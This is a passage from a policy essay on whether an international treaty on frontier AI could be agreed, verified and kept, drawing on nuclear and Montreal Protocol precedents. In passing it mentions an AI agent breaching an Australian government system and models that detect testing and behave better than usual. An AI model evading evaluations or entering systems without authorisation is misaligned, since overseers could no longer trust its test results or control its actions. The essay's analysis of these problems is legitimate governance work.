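The Medicare breach is the clearest case of a cross-border incident, since an American company's agent entered an Australian government system. Open weights cross borders as soon as someone in another country downloads them, and a pathogen that a terrorist developed with a model's help would spread wherever the model's developer was based.

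The statistics are weaker evidence than the cases. The World Internet Conference argues that national rules struggle to contain AI's risks, and cites 11,079 cyber incidents recorded in Europe between July 2023 and June 2024. Only 322 of these, about 3%, affected more than one EU state. Many of the others may have come from abroad, but the figures cover cyberattacks in general, most of which may have had nothing to do with AI. The report also cites a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Wider use of AI and more press attention would both raise that count, which also does not separate local harms from international ones.

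Many harms from AI stay within one country, and a country needs no treaty to restrict a hospital chatbot that gives bad advice. The case for an international instrument is therefore much stronger for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control than for hiring software or school essays.

President Trump disputes the danger itself. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that at the General Assembly in September 2026 he compared warnings that "AI is going to kill us all" with predictions about climate change that he considers false. His comparison is fair in that nobody has observed the worst outcomes, but it does not answer the evidence from the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, which does not rely on forecasts.

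A better objection is that the United States and China could control most of the risk without anyone else, since people in other countries would be much safer if both regulated their developers well. But each has a reason to wait for the other. The Council's panel describes countries and companies putting speed ahead of safety, and a government that slows its own companies bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. This makes the first premise convincing for the gravest risks, although an agreement between the two leading powers might deal with most of them.

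### Do present instruments leave a gap?

In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's advisory body found hundreds of guides and principles on AI, none of them "truly global in reach and comprehensive in coverage". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise says that many initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's convention is binding, but Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit its effect. The Future of Life Institute's undated map of the field, *Global Governance of AI*, lists no initiatives on emergency response. It may well predate the US–China channel for AI incidents, a limited step towards filling that gap.

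The Council's panel somewhat overstated the gap. Its mandate says that earlier efforts, from the Assembly's resolutions to the Bletchley Declaration, focused on "narrower forms of AI". That description fits the UNESCO Recommendation, but the Bletchley Declaration was largely about general-purpose models, and the EU's AI Act already had a chapter on them when the panel met.

Gill takes nearly the opposite view. "Most of the legislation already exists," he told Kommersant in October 2026, pointing to humanitarian law, human rights law and environmental obligations. He thinks the task is to connect this binding law to AI. The American government also thinks new international rules are unnecessary, but because it wants each country to legislate for itself.

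Gill's position has support in existing law. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships because it had failed to warn them of mines in its waters. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. So if the American government knew that a company's agents were breaking into Australian computers, it would arguably already have a duty to warn Australia. Existing law, including Security Council resolution 1540, also covers some of the worst uses of AI.

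The difficulty is the word "knowingly". Nobody has shown that Washington knew about the Medicare breach, and no federal law required OpenAI to report it. General law mostly applies after a harm, or once a government knows of a danger. It does not require a company to look for dangers before training or release, or to tell an official what it finds. General law therefore lacks requirements for precautions and warnings more than it lacks prohibitions, and an instrument limited to those requirements would be much shorter than a general treaty on AI.

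Good national laws could also fill much of this gap. A federal American law requiring testing, containment and notification would cover most of the leading developers. But other countries could not rely on it. President Biden's order on safety tests lasted less than fifteen months, and no foreign government had a right to object when his successor revoked it. States can also leave a treaty, but they usually have to give notice, which gives the other parties time to respond.

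## Whether such an instrument could be agreed, checked and kept

A dedicated instrument would work only if the key states agreed to it, could check one another's compliance, and stayed in it. At the end of 2026, agreement is the least secure of these conditions. The US government rejects international control of AI, while China calls for a global framework but has not said which duties it would accept.

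### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump objects partly on grounds of sovereignty and partly because of the American lead. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, which gives the United States a real incentive to refuse a cap on training. If both countries accepted one, American developers would stop at the ceiling and Chinese developers could spend the next seven months reaching it.

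The United States has also been building its own coalition. At the June 2026 Pax Silica summit of free-market economies, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said that governments should not treat AI mainly as something to restrict (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

The American government's dealings with China are less dismissive than its speeches at the UN. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains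 this agreement, so there is no text to check it against. Still, the American government is evidently willing to discuss testing with its one serious rival, and objects much more to an institution with authority over both.

Under the US Constitution, even a friendlier president would need two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. An executive agreement does not need that vote, but a later president can usually abandon it as easily as Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety tests. Public opinion may be less of a problem. Finke cites surveys suggesting that people in the United States and Britain would support limits on AI, though there is little data from most other countries.

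China sounds much more willing. In September its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a global framework based on broad consensus "at an early date", with the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

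But China risks little by asking for a framework while the United States is certain to refuse one. A framework based on consensus would also let China block any duty it disliked. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, accuses China of taking the high ground in its rhetoric "while conceding nothing on capability". The accusation is harsh, but no published Chinese statement accepts foreign inspectors in a Chinese AI laboratory.

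China and the United States both let international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate might well want the same exception for AI.

### Support elsewhere

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026. This shows attention to AI rather than support for a treaty, because a speaker who wanted cheaper computing power counts the same as one who wanted inspections.

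A better measure is the number of governments that have endorsed a specific proposal. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

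At its launch the call had 22 signatories, from the European Union and 20 countries, about a tenth of the UN's membership. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, but not of the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). The list remained open. Singapore's foreign minister soon went a little further and raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards.

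So there is a group of governments that could start negotiations, but it doesn't include either of the two whose consent matters most.

### The nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows what can happen when such a group goes ahead. A UN conference adopted it on 7 July 2017 with 122 states in favour, but all nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the negotiations. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and now has 95 signatories, but it has not led to the dismantling of any warheads. Finke notes that no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

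The treaty's supporters reply that it was meant to stigmatise the weapons first and remove them later. Some banks and pension funds have cited it when refusing to invest in companies that make the weapons. A treaty on frontier models might have a similar effect on investors, but the effect would be slow, and states outside the treaty would keep nearly all the computing power in the meantime.

The comparison with the nuclear weapons ban is too pessimistic in one respect. Nuclear powers don't sell warheads to the states that signed the ban, but OpenAI and Alibaba want customers all over the world. A treaty among their customers' countries could therefore use trade restrictions as leverage, as the Montreal Protocol did.

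### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

Manufacturers used the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol in refrigerators, spray cans and air conditioners. The protocol's authors feared that the factories making them would simply move to countries that hadn't joined. Article 4 dealt with this in stages:

1. Parties banned imports of the listed chemicals from states outside the protocol, within a year of its entry into force.
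2. They later banned exports of the chemicals to those states.
3. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.
4. They could exempt a state that had not joined but could show that it followed the same limits.

A country that stayed out would lose both supplies and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, had been expanding its own production of the chemicals but joined in 1992. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs to the treaty, though the effect of the trade rules is hard to separate from that of the fund.

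The United States was one of the protocol's main advocates, even though the Reagan administration generally disliked environmental regulation. American manufacturers expected to sell the substitutes, and government economists found that the benefits far exceeded the costs. An administration hostile to regulation can support a treaty, though it helps if the country's companies expect to profit.

The countries most likely to stay out of an AI treaty are those that supply the models. If the signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call banned models from countries outside a treaty, they would lose access to nearly all the best models. The American government might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.

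The fourth rule could solve part of this problem. A treaty could admit the models of any *company* that passed its tests, whatever the company's government thought of the treaty. Developers would then have a reason to comply even if the United States never joined. This would extend the method of the EU's AI Act to a larger market but, like the Act, it would not cover a model that a laboratory used only internally.

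Trade rules would be far more powerful once the United States and China joined. The two countries and their suppliers could then deny advanced chips to everyone else, as Belfield proposes, and few countries could build frontier models without those chips.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would need to know where advanced chips are, what large data centres are being used for, whether a training run followed the rules, and whether a model's test results can be trusted.

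Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, keeping a register of owners and auditing chips at random. Few companies would have to cooperate at the start, because many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control.

A random audit needs surprisingly few chips. If a share *q* of the registered chips has gone missing and inspectors ask to see *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one missing is

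1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

The model in the earlier example needed 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed does about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 days, so a run of that length would need about 17,000 H100s. That is only 0.1% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. But if 0.1% of the chips on a register were missing, an audit of 3,000 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

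The calculation assumes that the register is complete and that inspectors choose freely, but neither is guaranteed. Owners could hide chips they bought before the register began, smugglers already evade American export controls, and China makes some of its own AI chips. Counting things by serial number is an old and reliable technique, but no international register of AI chips exists.

**Data centres.** The biggest sites are hard to hide. Belfield expects that a training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Researchers at Epoch AI already track large sites through satellite images and building permits. But the 17,000 chips in the example would draw only about 25 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. Training a model also looks the same from above as running a chatbot for a million people, so inspectors would need to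 go inside or see usage records.

**Training runs.** Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Another method checks declared runs. The developer keeps its training data and dated copies of the weights, and an inspector repeats a short stretch of the training to see whether it produces the next copy. This can show that the developer described the run honestly, but not that there was no second run elsewhere.

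These methods are the least mature. No frontier developer has publicly submitted a full training run to either. In July 2026, Finke still treated large-scale monitoring of computing power as something states might build. He also mentions work from 2025 on a stronger device, in which each party holds a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop their development by withholding the key. He assumes that this device will not be available. Even if it were, few governments would want a rival to be able to shut down computers that their hospitals and banks use.

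**Test results.** Independent testing is already routine at a few laboratories, though only with their agreement. In September 2026 leading American companies pledged to use outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House (The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*). Inspectors could check that a company released the same model they tested by comparing short digital fingerprints of the weights, computed before and after release. The fingerprints would differ if even one weight had changed. They would not reveal changes to the tools or instructions around the model. They also would not show whether the model had detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual, which the UN Panel considers a growing problem.

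| What inspectors check | Main methods | Maturity in 2026 | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register, serial numbers, random audits | Familiar methods, but no international register | Smuggle chips, or make them in secret |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power records, visits | Outsiders track large sites; no international right to visit | Use several smaller sites |
| Training runs | Challenges to chips, repeating part of a run | Research proposals | Train on undeclared chips |
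| Test results | Independent tests, fingerprints of weights | In use where developers agree | Release a model that behaves well only in tests |

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that constraints on developing and deploying frontier models can be verified and independently audited. That is reasonable for very large sites and declared models, but there is no proven method yet to support a rule that depends on finding every medium-sized training run.

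### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

Like nuclear technology, frontier AI depends on scarce inputs from a few suppliers and on large, expensive facilities. Belfield considers these physical requirements the best reason to borrow from nuclear institutions, though that reason would be weaker if frontier training stopped needing large facilities.

The first difference is which states must accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises open only the sites they choose. An AI agency on that model would inspect countries such as Norway but not the laboratories in California and Hangzhou. A closer precedent is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). After it entered into force in 1994, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases.

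Physics also fixes the amount of material a bomb requires. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one. By contrast, the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls each year. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

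Timing is another problem, because an inspector who came once a year would probably arrive after a 100-day training run had ended. A cap on training would therefore need almost continuous monitoring. The IAEA had decades to improve its inspections. It opened in 1957, did not detect Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997.

### Staying in the agreement

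States leave an agreement either because it has achieved its purpose or because they no longer want it. Finke argues that good design makes the first exit more likely and the second less likely. Under the training cap he examines, no party could physically force another to comply, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter most to states that still gain from trading with one another.

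Finke thinks that forbidding withdrawal from such a treaty could backfire, because a government that changes its mind and has no lawful way out may stay in and cheat. He would therefore allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, mainly if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. If there were no such country, he would leave the withdrawal clause out.

His notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A party that saw an outsider begin to build could therefore leave before the outsider finished. In a study that Finke cites, about seven in ten of the 86 agreements have longer notice periods.

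The four-month notice period protects a party that leaves better than those that remain. The cap would limit training, but companies would still have huge data centres for running their existing models. A party could secretly plan a larger training run, give notice, and switch those data centres to training on the day the notice expired. The others would have only those four months to respond, so monitoring data centres is as important for keeping the agreement as for checking compliance.

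The treaty would run for five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, and these would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

A lot could change in five years. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after five years a run at the cap would achieve what once took

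3<sup>5</sup> = 243

times as much. Progress would probably be slower than that under a cap, since developers also use computing power to find better methods. But the parties might have to lower the cap to keep the same level of safety, and Finke's scheme is mainly about when to raise it. The ending is also risky, because a party that wants the treaty to lapse only has to keep disagreeing. Finke suggests that the consent of a subset of the parties could be enough, which would help if the others accepted being outvoted.

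Earlier arms treaties have a mixed record. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after thirty years, to build defences that the treaty forbade. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons, but it is the only state to have used that treaty's exit clause. Five European countries, including Finland, left the ban on anti-personnel landmines in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party. The convention has no inspections, so the Soviet Union could stay in it without giving up the programme.

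These cases suggest that states keep an agreement as long as they want what it gives them. For AI, the benefit would be confidence that the other side is also holding back, and that confidence would have little basis without checks.

### Where to negotiate

The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance developing at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow US–China arrangement on incidents, and the UN's universal processes. A treaty could start at any of the three.

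Negotiation among all states at the UN has the strongest claim to legitimacy, since an accident or an engineered disease could harm people anywhere. The usual objection is that it takes too long, and the Indian Express article cites the UN's cybersecurity talks as an example. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took about a decade to establish that international law applies to cyberspace. It produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015 and then deadlocked, and in 2018 the Assembly split the work into two rival tracks. The outcomes of the permanent body that followed are still non-binding. The best reply is that states negotiated the Outer Space Treaty at the UN in under four years. Disagreement among the main powers caused the delay in cyberspace, and it would also arise in negotiations among fewer states.

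A small group of frontier states could act faster and would cover nearly all frontier training. The Tribune objects that two powers would be making rules for everybody, and that their channel does nothing to include others. It also complains that the two governments have not published a definition of an AI incident, so neither can be sure when to use the channel. One defence of a small group is that a Kenyan is safer if American and Chinese laboratories contain their models properly, whether or not Kenya helped write the rules. This defence works well for safety duties such as containment and warnings, but it is much weaker for rules on who may buy chips or build models, which two dominant suppliers could easily write to suit themselves.

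Like-minded coalitions can start without the United States or China. The signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call could agree on tests, share incident reports and set common terms for market access. Their weakness is limited coverage, especially of Chinese open-weight models, which developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use. The two powers also have their own groups. China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and invites more countries to join, while the United States has Pax Silica.

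A small group of states could also write the text before the UN opens it to all states, as happened with the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other states then won stronger promises on access to civilian nuclear technology and on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970.

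| Forum | Legitimacy | Speed | Coverage of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal UN negotiation | High | Slow unless the main powers agree | Complete only if the United States and China join |
| United States and China, perhaps with a few others | Low | Potentially fast | Nearly complete |
| Like-minded coalition | Moderate | Fast | Small, plus influence through markets |
| Small group, then the UN | Moderate, higher if others can change the draft | Moderate | Nearly complete, and able to grow |

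When a small group writes the text first, critics object that states joining later can only accept or reject it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial counterexample, because the non-nuclear states did change the draft, but many of them complain that the nuclear powers never kept their promise to disarm. For AI, the equivalent promise would be access to models and computing power. Developing countries would be wise to ask for the funding and delivery dates to be written into the treaty itself.

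This is the most promising of the four routes because it starts with the states that control the risk and still gives the others something to bargain over. But it can't start without the United States and China. One possible setting is the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027 and which includes both powers and several large developing countries. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its presidency and wants a single set of global principles and standards, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

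The UN process could help before then. Costa Rica has asked governments to agree on compatible incident reporting before the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. A shared definition of an AI incident would give the United States and China a threshold for using their channel, and they could adopt it without signing a treaty.
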